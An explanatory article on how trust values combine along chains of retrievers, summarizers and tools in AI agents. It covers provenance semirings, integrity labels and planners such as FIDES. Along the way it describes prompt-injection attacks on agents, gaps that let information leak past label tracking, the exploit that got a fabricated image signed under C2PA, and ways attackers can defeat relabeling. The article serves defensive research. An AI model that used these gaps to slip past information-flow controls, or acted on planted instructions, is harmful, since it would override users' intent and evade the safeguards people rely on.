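# How trust should be combined across chains of tools, retrievers and summarizers in AI systems

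## What a derivation chain is and what trust in its output means

A large language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Developers now connect these models to search engines, file readers, databases and stored notes from earlier sessions, and let them choose which to call and in what order. A system built this way is an agent, and the things it can call are its tools. Some agents also pass parts of a job to other agents. A fact that an agent gives a user has often gone through several programs, any of which may have altered it.

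A derivation chain is the ordered series of steps by which a claim passes from a source to the output that a user or a later tool receives. A step is one component that fetches, converts, summarizes or combines data. A composition rule is a function that takes rough estimates of how far to trust each source and step and turns them into one value for how much trust the output deserves.

### From a source to an answer

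Suppose a heating engineer asks an assistant whether a particular pump tolerates water at 90 °C. The assistant finds the manufacturer's PDF datasheet. An extractor converts the page into plain text, a summarizer (usually another language model) condenses the text to a sentence or two, and the assistant answers yes. The engineer cannot tell from that answer whether the extractor took the temperature from the right row of the table, or whether the summarizer shortened "90 °C for brief periods" to "90 °C".

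To find out, the engineer needs a record of what happened. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on such records. It uses "trace" for the material that an agent run consumes and produces: instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, messages between agents, and the final response. A trace becomes provenance once it also records how these items relate, for instance that a particular summarizer produced a sentence from a particular file. *PROV-DM* (2013), the provenance data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. For a derivation chain, the provenance record lists the sources and steps that produced an item.

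A process can use something without its result deriving from it. The W3C document gives the example of a painter who mixes a color that never reaches the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. An assistant may likewise open five pages and draw on only one, so a log that lists all five overstates the chain. A citation that the model writes itself may also name a page that contributed nothing. Wang and colleagues rank these self-declared links as the weakest kind because nothing outside the model confirms them. Even a perfect record shows only where the content came from, not whether the summarizer worked properly or whether the datasheet was right to begin with.

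### Three meanings of trust

People who say they "trust" an output may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ for the same item.

Authenticity concerns who produced the item. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) calls this data origin authentication, meaning corroboration that data comes from its claimed source. The usual tool is a digital signature, a value the signer computes from the file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. Shirey points out that nobody can verify the data's claimed origin once it has been altered.

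Integrity here concerns whether an untrusted party could have influenced an item. Shirey calls this source integrity, which depends on how trustworthy the data's sources and handling procedures are. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses integrity labels to mark the data an agent processes as trusted or untrusted. The labels are meant to stop prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or email and the agent that processes the text carries them out. The label "untrusted" means only that an outsider could have written some of the data, and the content may still be accurate and harmless.

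Reliability concerns whether the claim is likely to be true. It is defined here as the probability that a source or step is sound on a given kind of item. A source is sound if its claim is correct, and a step is sound if it passes on its input without changing the claim. The definition specifies the kind of item because an extractor that does well on running text may do badly on tables. The nearest entry in Shirey's glossary is "correctness integrity", the property that the information behind the data is accurate and consistent, but Shirey warns writers not to use that term without defining it.

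Under these definitions, a sound step can produce a false output. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tests this on fifteen systems that answer from retrieved documents. The researchers keep the question fixed, edit one assertion in the document so that it supports a wrong answer, and count how often a model abandons an answer it got right without the document. A model that switches has followed its evidence faithfully, and the error entered earlier in the chain.

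An episode from September 2025 shows how a signed item can be false and how an untrusted item can be true. Nikon's Z6 III camera could sign its photographs under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which attaches a signed history to a media file. Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, generated a picture of a pug flying an airplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format, and exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signature on this fabricated picture validated.

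According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid C2PA signature certifies that nobody has changed the metadata since signing and ties it to a particular key, but does not establish whether the metadata is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true" and that anything further depends on how far one trusts the signer. A missing signature leaves the item's origin unresolved but does not show that the item is fake, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes.

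Horshack had reported the flaw in a forum post, which a cautious agent would label untrusted because forums accept text from outsiders. But the post was correct. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that Nikon suspended the signing service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then confirmed it would revoke all the certificates it had issued. Software that treated signed content as true and untrusted content as false would have accepted the signed pug image and rejected the warning.

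The same confusion can affect a calculation. Somebody might enter 1.0 as the reliability of the pump's datasheet because its signature checks out, but the signature only establishes that the datasheet is authentic. The manufacturer may still have misprinted the temperature.

### The pump example in numbers

In the full version of the example, the assistant finds two documents, the datasheet and a forum post by an owner of the same pump, and both support answering yes. The figures below are invented for illustration.

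| | Source | Conversion to text | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | Manufacturer's datasheet, 0.98 | PDF extractor, 0.95 | Summarizer, 0.90 |
| Path B | Forum post, 0.60 | Page scraper, 0.95 | The same summarizer, 0.90 |

Each number is a reliability. The 0.98 means that datasheets of this kind state the temperature limit correctly 98 times in 100, and the 0.90 means that the summarizer preserves such a claim 9 times in 10. The integrity label is "untrusted" for the forum post and "trusted" for the datasheet and all the software.

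To keep the arithmetic manageable, the example leaves out the search that found the documents and assumes that both concern the right pump. It also assumes that the owner on the forum wrote from experience and did not copy the datasheet. The summarizer handles both texts in one pass and is either sound for both or unsound for both. Otherwise, the components fail independently.

If we use this table to compute the probability that everything on a path is sound, the result is a lower bound on the probability that the answer is true. A broken chain can still produce a true answer by luck. For example, the extractor might take a figure from the wrong row that happens to match the correct one.

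### Joint use, alternative derivations and shared ancestors

Path A supports the answer only if the datasheet, the extractor and the summarizer are all sound. This is joint use, in which an output needs all of its inputs and one bad input can spoil it. Joint use can also involve several documents. If the engineer had asked whether the pump suits a certain boiler, the assistant would have needed both the pump's limit and the boiler's outlet temperature, and an error in either could have made the answer wrong.

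Paths A and B, by contrast, are alternative derivations, because each leads to the same claim and either would suffice without the other. If the extractor garbles the datasheet, the forum post still supports the claim. Database researchers have an algebra for the distinction between joint and alternative use. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains that multiplication represents joint use and addition represents alternative use, and *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) states the two as separate formal properties.

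But the two paths are not fully separate, because both use the same summarizer. If it drops the words "for brief periods" from both texts, both paths will give the same wrong answer and seem to confirm each other. The summarizer is a shared ancestor, meaning a source or step on which two apparently separate derivations both depend. The datasheet would be one too if the forum user had copied the figure from it, and path B would then add no evidence that the manufacturer printed the right number.

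Copying of this sort is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. They call this a lower bound because their sample missed many of the matching articles. They also showed language models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reprints from different outlets. Phi4, another small model, went from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reports reprinted a single wire story made no significant difference to either model. The same note reduced acceptance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, from 76% to zero.

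Agents can share ancestors even when nobody has copied anything. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents built on the same model family, or drawing on the same document collection or upstream tool, may supply much less independent information than three messages suggest. Summaries make the overlap harder to spot. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that when several agents worked from one shared feed in an experiment, acceptance of a rumor stayed above 50% under majority voting and also under review by a judge model, even though the judge had access to the original material.

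Ignoring a shared ancestor overstates the evidence, but counting all the reports that descend from it as one can discard useful evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) used a simple model in which one source issues three reports on a yes-or-no question, each correct 65% of the time. If the reports err independently, three that agree carry as much weight as three reports from separate sources. They are worth 1.70 independent reports when the correlation between their correctness is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and one only when they are completely dependent. The researchers then told several language models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases where the reports in fact erred independently, and their estimates moved further from the correct probabilities.

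### Four rules, and what to ask of them

Four families of composition rule recur in work on agents and in the older fields that faced the same problem.

- The minimum rule gives the output the lowest trust value among its sources and steps, so that, with the labels of Kolluri and colleagues, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.
- The product rule multiplies the trust values along the chain, the operation by which *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines the combination of two trust values, although the paper's full score for an add-on skill also takes a minimum over the skills on which it depends.
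- The weighted rule multiplies each trust value by a weight and adds up the results, the method by which *AgentAudit* (2026) merges ten component scores into one score for an agent.
- The learned rule estimates from past data how far to rely on each source or step, or how to weight them when combining, and Shao and colleagues cite examples of both from research on data integration and sensors.

The pump example suggests some tests for all of them. If the extractor is replaced with one that garbles four tables in five, trust in path A should collapse, however good the datasheet is. Adding a decent translator and a decent second summarizer should lower trust a little, because each could change the claim. A post from a second owner who has run the pump at 90 °C for two winters should raise trust in the answer, while ten reposts of the datasheet should raise it little or not at all.

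A summarizer may also return "sources confirm that the pump tolerates 90 °C" without naming the sources. The designer has to decide what trust value the rule gives such a claim. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory for teams of agents. Its trust score includes a factor for chain length, which starts at 1 and drops by 0.10 for a summary and 0.08 for a message between agents, to a minimum of 0.35. Another factor is the lowest trust value among the recorded sources, and the system uses 0.80 when the memory holds no record of a source. Losing the record of the forum post therefore raises the source value of a claim that rests on it from 0.60 to 0.80.

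## How databases carry annotations through a derivation

To apply any of the four rules, a designer has to know which inputs an answer needed and which it could have done without. Databases can supply this information for their own answers. A relational database stores data in tables, and a query builds new rows from the stored ones with a few standard operations. A join combines a row from one table with a matching row from another, so the output row depends on both. A union merges two tables, so a row appears in the output if either table contains it.

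Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, gave every input row its own symbol and had each operation combine the symbols as it processed the rows. A join multiplies the symbols of the rows it matches. A union adds the symbols of identical rows, and so does a projection, which drops columns and merges any rows that have become identical. Every output row therefore has a polynomial, in which each term lists a set of input rows that together are sufficient to produce it, and different terms represent alternative ways to do so.

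Earlier methods kept only the set of input rows that contributed to each output row. In one of the paper's examples, two input rows are labelled x and y, and the query produces one output row with the polynomial 2x² + xy and another with 2y² + xy. The term 2x² means that the first row can be derived in two ways that each use x twice, and xy is a third derivation that uses both inputs. The set of contributors is {x, y} for both output rows, so it doesn't show that they depend on y differently. If y turns out to be unreliable, the first row can still be derived from x alone, but every derivation of the second uses y.

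Trust was one of the original reasons for this work. Green and colleagues wanted ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between separate databases, to support trust conditions based on provenance.

### Storing the polynomial and evaluating it later

The annotations must form a commutative semiring, which is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that behave much as they do for whole numbers. Order and grouping don't affect the result of either operation. Multiplication distributes over addition, so a·(b + c) equals a·b + a·c. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Subtraction and division need not exist. The operations can be any pair that obeys these laws. For numbers from 0 to 1, for example, "addition" can mean taking the larger of two numbers and "multiplication" taking the smaller.

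The laws matter because database engines rearrange queries to run them faster. Green and colleagues proved that a standard list of rearrangements preserves the annotations if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring.

They also proved that a system can run the query once with symbols, store the polynomial, and later replace each symbol with a value from any commutative semiring, getting the same result as if it had run the query with those values from the start. This property makes the method useful for trust. In the example, suppose the table holds five copies of row x and one of row y. Then 2x² + xy comes to 2·25 + 5 = 55, the number of copies of the output row that the query returns when it counts duplicates.

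Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, list several semirings that can be used this way. One uses maximum and minimum. Another uses maximum and multiplication, and they treat its values as confidence scores. A third computes the security clearance a reader needs, taking the highest classification among facts used together and the lowest across alternative derivations.

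A company that loses trust in a forum can lower the forum's value and recompute, without running the extractor or summarizer again. If a manufacturer withdraws a datasheet, the company sets the datasheet's symbol to 0, and every term that contains it disappears. Outside ordinary databases, the property that allows this may need further conditions. In *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics*, Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza (2023) proved a version for a family of languages that describe concepts and their relations, but only for semirings in which adding a value to itself leaves it unchanged. This condition holds when addition takes the maximum, but not when it counts copies.

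### The pump example evaluated three ways

Here d stands for the datasheet, e for the PDF extractor, f for the forum post, g for the page scraper and s for the summarizer. Green and colleagues gave symbols only to data, but a processing step can have one too. Bourgaux and colleagues mention a simple way to do this, which is to treat each rule of inference as one more fact that the derivation needs. The polynomial for "yes, the pump tolerates 90 °C" is then s·d·e + s·f·g.

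Taking the minimum along each path and the maximum across paths gives path A 0.90 (set by the summarizer) and path B 0.60 (set by the forum post), so the answer gets 0.90. Multiplying along each path instead gives 0.838 and 0.513, so the answer gets 0.838. The answer gets path A's value both times because taking the maximum discards every path but the best. The forum post therefore adds nothing, and neither would a post from a second owner who had run the pump at 90 °C for two winters.

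The probability that at least one path is entirely sound does take the second path into account. The datasheet and extractor are both sound with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, and the forum post and scraper with probability 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Both branches fail with probability 0.069 × 0.43, or about 0.030, so at least one holds with probability 0.970. The summarizer must also be sound, so the final probability is 0.873.

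A system cannot get this figure by keeping one number per path and combining the two at the end. If it stores 0.838 and 0.513 and treats the paths as independent, it will compute 1 − 0.162 × 0.487 = 0.921, which is higher than the reliability of the summarizer both paths share. That result would be correct if the paths used two separate summarizers of the same quality, and 0.838 would be correct if path B could be sound only when path A was. The two stored numbers are the same in all three cases. Logicians say that probabilities are not truth-functional, meaning that the probability of "A or B" depends on how A and B overlap as well as on their separate probabilities.

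Combining two probabilities as if they were independent does not obey the distributive law. The factored form s·(d·e + f·g) gives 0.873 and the expanded form s·d·e + s·f·g gives 0.921, although they are the same polynomial. The factored form is correct here because each symbol occurs only once in it.

Probabilistic databases avoid the problem by carrying events through the query and computing probabilities afterwards. An event is the set of circumstances in which a row is present, and events form a semiring, with union as addition and intersection as multiplication. In the example from Green and colleagues, x has probability 0.5. Using x twice is the same event as using it once, so the output row that can be derived from x alone also has probability 0.5, whereas multiplying the probabilities for x² would have given 0.25.

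The polynomial also handles copying, if someone has recorded it. If the forum user took the figure from the datasheet, the second term becomes s·d·f·g. If f, now the chance that the user copied the figure correctly, is still 0.60, the probability falls to 0.863. However many reposts appear, every term will contain s and d, so the probability cannot exceed 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882.

Now suppose the summarizer needed both documents, taking the temperature from the datasheet and the fact that the pump can run continuously from the forum post. The polynomial is then the single term s·d·e·f·g, where s appears once because the summarizer handled both texts in one pass.

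| Evaluation | Either document suffices | Both documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum and minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Maximum and multiplication | 0.838 | 0.478 |
| Probability, independent components | 0.873 | 0.478 |

Both columns have the same components with the same reliabilities, so the differences come only from whether a plus sign or a multiplication sign joins the two documents.

### A language model does not specify the sign

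In a database, the query operator determines how annotations are combined. A join multiplies them and a union adds them, because the designers of the query language fixed what each operator does. A summarizer's output doesn't show which operation applies, because the model can return the same sentence from two documents whether it needed both, either one, or neither.

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) reconstruct provenance from outside the model, because the computation inside it is unknown and they cannot track provenance through it as a database does. Asking the model which sentences it used is a poor substitute for tracking. They had three older models name the sentences behind their answers, then asked the same question again with only those sentences as context. GPT-4o reached the same answer about 74% of the time,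 GPT-4o mini 65% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%.

Their own system, BLIP, removes text and checks whether the answer stays the same. It stops when removing any one of the remaining sentences would change the answer, and it can search for several such minimal sets. This comes close to recovering a polynomial, since the sentences in one set work jointly and different sets are alternatives. For the pump, a tester could delete the forum post and then, separately, the datasheet. If the answer stays "yes" both times, either document is enough for the model. If each deletion changes the answer, the model needed both. Removing sentences one at a time took more than two hours on documents averaging 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while BLIP needs about the same resources as the original question.

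Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a passage that suffices for the model may be too little for a person. One reason is that the model may already have known the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested six models on claims that came either from the model's memory or from the supplied passage. With no passage at all, the models produced the value for 33% to 84% of the memory-based claims and 10% to 60% of the passage-based claims. Once the passage was in the prompt, the internal signals the researchers measured were not useful for distinguishing the two kinds. The pump's polynomial may therefore need another term for the model's memory, whose reliability on pump temperatures nobody has measured.

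A cautious designer could assume that the model needed everything it read. Under the minimum and product rules, this assumption never overstates trust in the recorded documents and steps. But each extra page the retriever fetches can lower the score and never raise it, even when the page independently confirms the answer.

### Negation and aggregation

Some answers depend on something being absent. For example, a new service bulletin could overturn the answer "No service bulletin restricts this pump to 80 °C." Damásio, Analyti and Antoniou (2012), in *Provenance for SPARQL queries*, give an example in SPARQL, a query language for linked data on the web. A query asks for each person's account and, if there is one, the homepage of the account's provider. David has an account at a bank, and the bank has a homepage, so the answer uses both facts. If the homepage is deleted, the query instead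 returns David's account with a blank beside it. This second answer depends on the homepage being missing, which a polynomial built only from the facts present cannot express.

One repair, from Damásio and colleagues, uses a semiring with a limited form of subtraction. Another, from *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019), gives each fact two symbols, one for its truth and one for its falsehood, because a statement's value does not in general determine the value of its negation. Difference, recursion and queries over moving windows of data still have no standard treatment, according to *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026).

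Language models have the same problem even on questions without negation. When Lin and colleagues added randomly chosen sentences from the document back to a sufficient set, the answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of cases on average, depending on the model. In the rest, the added sentences changed an answer that the model could already derive.

Aggregation causes a different problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and Lin and colleagues point out that the number 3 by itself is a minimal set that reproduces this average, which is useless as an explanation. The algebra can represent aggregates, and *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes a way to collect such polynomials on any database system and evaluate them numerically later. In an aggregate, however, the plus sign means that several rows contributed to the total,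 rather than that any one of them would have sufficed. Applying maximum and minimum to an average of five sensor readings would therefore give the average the trust value of the most trusted sensor, although a fault in any of the five would make the average wrong.

### Applying the algebra to language models

The most direct attempt, *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026), uses a database, not the language model, to compute the final answer. The model turns text into a graph of short statements, each linked to the exact words behind it, and translates the user's question into a database query. The database then returns the answer along with its polynomial. This produced a complete trace from answer to source text for 193 of 200 benchmark questions in one set and 118 of 200 in a harder set. The conditions were generous, since the model received the right passages and had access to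 the expected answer while building the graph and the query.

Some correct answers had bad derivations. When asked when the publisher of the game Labyrinth closed, the system correctly returned 1986, but its query did not identify which company had published the game. The polynomial accurately described this faulty computation.

*Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's summary of a table after the model has written it. It converts each claim, such as "no reviewers mention vegan options", into a query and cites the rows that justify its verdict. The citations follow Grädel and Tannen's treatment of negation. On 32 claims about restaurant reviews and customer support messages, it reached an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. To save money, it returns a single term of the polynomial, often the first it finds. One term is enough to justify a verdict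 but not to compute trust. If the first term for the pump were s·f·g, the product rule would give 0.513 instead of the 0.838 available from the full polynomial.

Two other systems use the algebra for control and record-keeping. Summers and Wu enforce rules about which rows may flow into a result, including results that will go into a model's prompt, and measured almost no slowdown on five database engines. The rules refer to the expanded list of terms because a stored polynomial can contain four symbols under one query plan and three under an equivalent one. The method covers only queries in which adding input cannot remove an answer. *TOKI* (2026) attaches semiring annotations to the log entry written when a new fact contradicts an old one in an agent's memory, so that the old fact can be recovered.

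*PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) offers proofs but no experiments. It shows that every statement its retrieval system certifies is true if the sources are correct, the stored statements match those sources, and the inference rules are valid. It also shows that replacing any learned component, such as the model that ranks documents, does not change the standard for certification. The paper acknowledges that matching statements to sources is a strong assumption when a language model extracts the statements. The model may believe a passage asserts something it does not, so *PAGR* requires an independent check before a statement enters the store.

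Finding the quoted words in the source isn't enough to show that they support the answer. In one case that El Amrani and Galárraga inspected, the system was asked which country a film's director came from. It correctly answered India and cited the exact position of the word "Indian" in the text, but that word described the film, not the director.

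## The minimum rule: integrity labels on agent data

The minimum rule gives an answer the lowest trust value among the inputs the model read, as though the answer needed all of them. Computer security researchers have worked on this principle since the 1970s, using integrity labels instead of probabilities. Several systems for controlling agents now apply the label version.

### Denning's lattice and Biba's low-water mark

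In 1976 Dorothy Denning proposed labeling each piece of data in a computer and arranging the labels in a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a single closest label at least as restrictive as both. Data computed from two inputs receives that label. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", anything computed from one of each is untrusted. Papers in this tradition usually put the most restrictive label at the top and call the operation a join or upper bound. If the labels are ranked by trust instead, the same operation is a minimum.

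Denning's lattice served mainly to protect secrets. In 1977 Kenneth Biba applied similar ideas to integrity. Under Biba's strict policy, a program with a high integrity level may not read data from a lower level. Under the low-water mark policy, it may read the data, but its level then drops to that of the data. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes the lowest level of information that somebody is exposed to as "polluting" them. Agent systems generally follow the low-water mark policy, because an assistant that could not read web pages would be of little use.

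Some systems use more than two integrity levels. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, a program that checks every tool call an agent makes. It ranks system instructions highest, followed by user input, output from trusted tools, output from untrusted tools, and finally tool descriptions, which a malicious server can rewrite. A tool call gets the lowest level of any data it derives from, however many steps back.

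Labels do not have to form a single scale. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list everyone who could have written to a document. If A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, text drawn from both is labeled with all four names. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of labels that pair integrity with date. Combining a trusted document from last month with an untrusted one from today gives "untrusted, last month", which is worse than either input's label.

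### How FIDES applies the rule

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a planner that tracks labels while an agent works. A planner is the program that passes messages between the user, the language model and the tools. Suppose the heating engineer tells the assistant, "If this pump tolerates 90 °C, order one." Ordering spends money, so the designer has marked the ordering tool as consequential. The basic procedure, without the refinements described later, is as follows.

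1. A message arrives with a label. The engineer's request is trusted by default. The tool that fetches web pages labels the forum post untrusted.
2. The planner adds the message to the conversation history and updates the context label, which covers the whole history. Once the forum post is in the history, the context label is "untrusted".
3. The language model reads the history and replies. The planner cannot tell which messages shaped the reply, so it gives the reply the context label.
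4. If the reply requests a tool call, the choice of tool and all the arguments inherit that label. The request to order the pump is therefore untrusted, even though the engineer asked for it.
5. Before the call runs, ordinary program code checks it against a policy. A consequential call needs a trusted choice of tool and trusted arguments, so the planner blocks the order. When a call passes, its result gets the combined label of the call, the arguments and whatever data the tool read, and it enters the history as a new message.

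No language model takes part in the check, so no wording in the forum post can persuade it to allow the order.

### What the labels guarantee

Under this policy, an agent cannot take a consequential action if the model generated the request from text that included untrusted data. The guarantee holds if the labels are correct and the user, the model and the tools' code are trustworthy.

The formal proof by Costa and colleagues concerns secrets and covers only data that moves directly from one place to another. An action that is not taken can also carry information. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found such a gap in CaMeL, another planner that tracks labels. When a condition depends on a secret, CaMeL relabels the variables in the branch that runs. A variable that only the skipped branch would have changed keeps its old label, even though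 its unchanged value can reveal the secret. Chinaei makes a similar point about refused tool calls. A refusal returns no data to label but still gives the model information, so the Agentic Reference Monitor treats the next call as influenced by the refusal.

A claim can be labeled trusted and still be false. If an installed extractor garbles four tables in five, its output from the datasheet stays trusted, because no outsider could have influenced it. Chinaei calls the minimum a worst-case bound on provenance and says it does not measure the quality of the content.

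An action that satisfies the policy can also be based on weak evidence. In one test of FIDES, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner had hidden the untrusted subject lines from the model. The model labeled a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, without requesting the subject line, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the model had read only trusted data.

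### FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo has 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and 36 attacks that planted text is meant to make the agent carry out. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the attacks used it. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the basic planner carried out 152 attacks without the policy that checks tool calls and none with it. FIDES allowed 21 without the policy and none with it.

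AgentDojo's own scoring counts three successful attacks against FIDES with the policy on. The researchers inspected the apparent successes against all planners and discounted some, including attacks that changed only the wording of a text and not which actions the agent took. That exclusion is reasonable when the goal is to protect actions, but it would also discount an attack that inserted a false sentence about a pump's temperature limit.

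The price was in completed tasks. The table gives the percentage that each planner finished when nobody was attacking it.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected basic planner completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with its policy completed 50%. About 24 of those 34 points were lost even without the policy, because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in which FIDES hides data. That part of the loss shrank to about 6 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. When both planners ran under the policy, FIDES beat the basic planner by 8 points using GPT-4o and 16 using o1.

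A better model cannot recover all of the rest, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

### One untrusted item marks everything after it

The basic planner did so badly under the policy because its context label can only get worse. *APPA* (2026), which describes another label-tracking system, shows that with finitely many labels, a label can drop only a finite number of times before it settles. With two labels it can drop only once, and the first untrusted web page causes that drop. Researchers call the general problem label creep.

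Microsoft includes FIDES in its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Its documentation warns that once the text of an untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. Data the task doesn't need can also lower the context label. In one of the Slack tasks, the planner asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the list lowered the label.

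In the pump example, the summarizer reads the datasheet and the forum post in one pass, so the summary is untrusted and the planner refuses the order. The post agrees with the datasheet, yet if the retriever had missed the post, the summary would have been trusted and the order would have gone through. Either document is enough to support the answer, so the answer's polynomial is s·d·e + s·f·g, but the minimum rule evaluates it as s·d·e·f·g, as though both were required.

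Kolluri and colleagues call this default a conservative over-approximation, meaning that any error it makes is to trust too little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem. It suggests graded labels that estimate how much each source influenced an output.

Designers can limit how much usefulness a system loses to integrity labels by changing its layout. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulates systems of different sizes and layouts, with the tools distributed among the agents in different ways. Some features of the layout closely tracked the loss, with rank correlations as strong as 0.96, where 1 would mean a perfect match. But no layout removed the loss completely.

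### Hiding untrusted data in variables

FIDES is designed to keep the context label from dropping. When a tool returns a result, FIDES stores any part that would lower the label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents. For instance, it could ask the email tool to send the forum post to a colleague. The policy can require a trusted choice of tool and a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

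Sometimes the agent needs information from the hidden text. FIDES then gives the text to a second language model that has no tools, and stores the output in another variable that is still untrusted. *SPA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that keep data between requests, applies the same principle to email summaries. The summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity, so having a model rephrase a claim does not raise the claim's integrity.

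Hiding protects the agent's choice of action more than the content it passes on. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could tell the second model to write an empty summary, which the agent would then send.

The pump order raises another difficulty, because the agent must know the answer before it can decide whether to order. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a fixed list, and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then accept an untrusted "yes", because one bit is too little to carry an instruction such as "send the user's files to this address". But that bit is enough to decide whether the agent orders the pump. If the forum post is wrong, the second model can return a false "yes" and the agent will buy the wrong pump. The restriction prevents outsiders from adding new options, but they can still influence which option the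 agent picks.

Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't measure its benefit. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor reviewing a particular run cannot tell whether a value admitted this way was harmless.

### Labelling each field separately

The fields in a database record or tool call may come from different places. The Agentic Reference Monitor can mark the name in a contact record as trusted and the email address as untrusted. It would then block a message to that address without blocking other uses of the record. Chinaei tested the monitor on three handmade attacks, one of which used a record like this. It stopped each attack in under a millisecond. A simpler check, which tested only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, missed all three. These tests give little evidence of how often the monitor would block legitimate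 work.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) measures the benefit more directly, using tasks that legitimately mix trusted and untrusted data. It compares four levels of enforcement, all of which stopped every attack. The lowest level allowed 8.3% of the legitimate tasks, the next allowed 58.3%, and the top two, which checked each argument of a tool call separately, allowed 100%.

In that experiment, the system received perfect information about the origin of every argument, which a real agent often lacks. The datasheet and the forum post can have separate labels while they remain separate documents, but once the summarizer has merged them into "The pump tolerates 90 °C", only one field is left to label. Somebody also has to assign the labels, and Chinaei notes that labelling by field adds no protection if every field inherits the label of the whole record.

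### Recomputing the answer from fewer inputs

Siddiqui and colleagues handle the merged sentence by regenerating it. The model first answers from all the documents. Their method then removes the untrusted ones and measures how well the model predicts the same answer from the rest. If the model predicts it nearly as well, the model answers again from the trusted documents alone, and the method returns the new answer with the label "trusted". With more than two labels, the method repeats the test for each better label that the documents allow.

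The test in the middle might conclude that the forum post had no influence when the whole answer came from it. The label would still be correct, because the returned answer comes from a run in which the model never saw the post. This mistake can make the returned answer worse or different, but it cannot put untrusted content under a trusted label.

The researchers tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, a model family from 2023. They wrote 40 conversations in which an assistant used search tools. In 20 of them, the trusted documents were enough to answer. The method improved the label in 17 of these 20 conversations with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. When the researchers instead asked the models which documents had mattered, the label improved in 9 and 16 conversations, respectively. Rerunning the model barely changed how closely its answers matched the reference answers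 in these 20 conversations.

News articles were harder. For 647 of 3,465 questions, the answer deserved a better label than the minimum rule would give. Even when the retriever always found the right articles, the method correctly labeled only 57% of these answers with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one.

It also requires extra model calls. With only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", one test and one rerun are enough. With many labels that cannot be ranked against each other, the number of tests can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting documents that change the original answer. The trusted documents then no longer reproduce that answer, so the label stays low.

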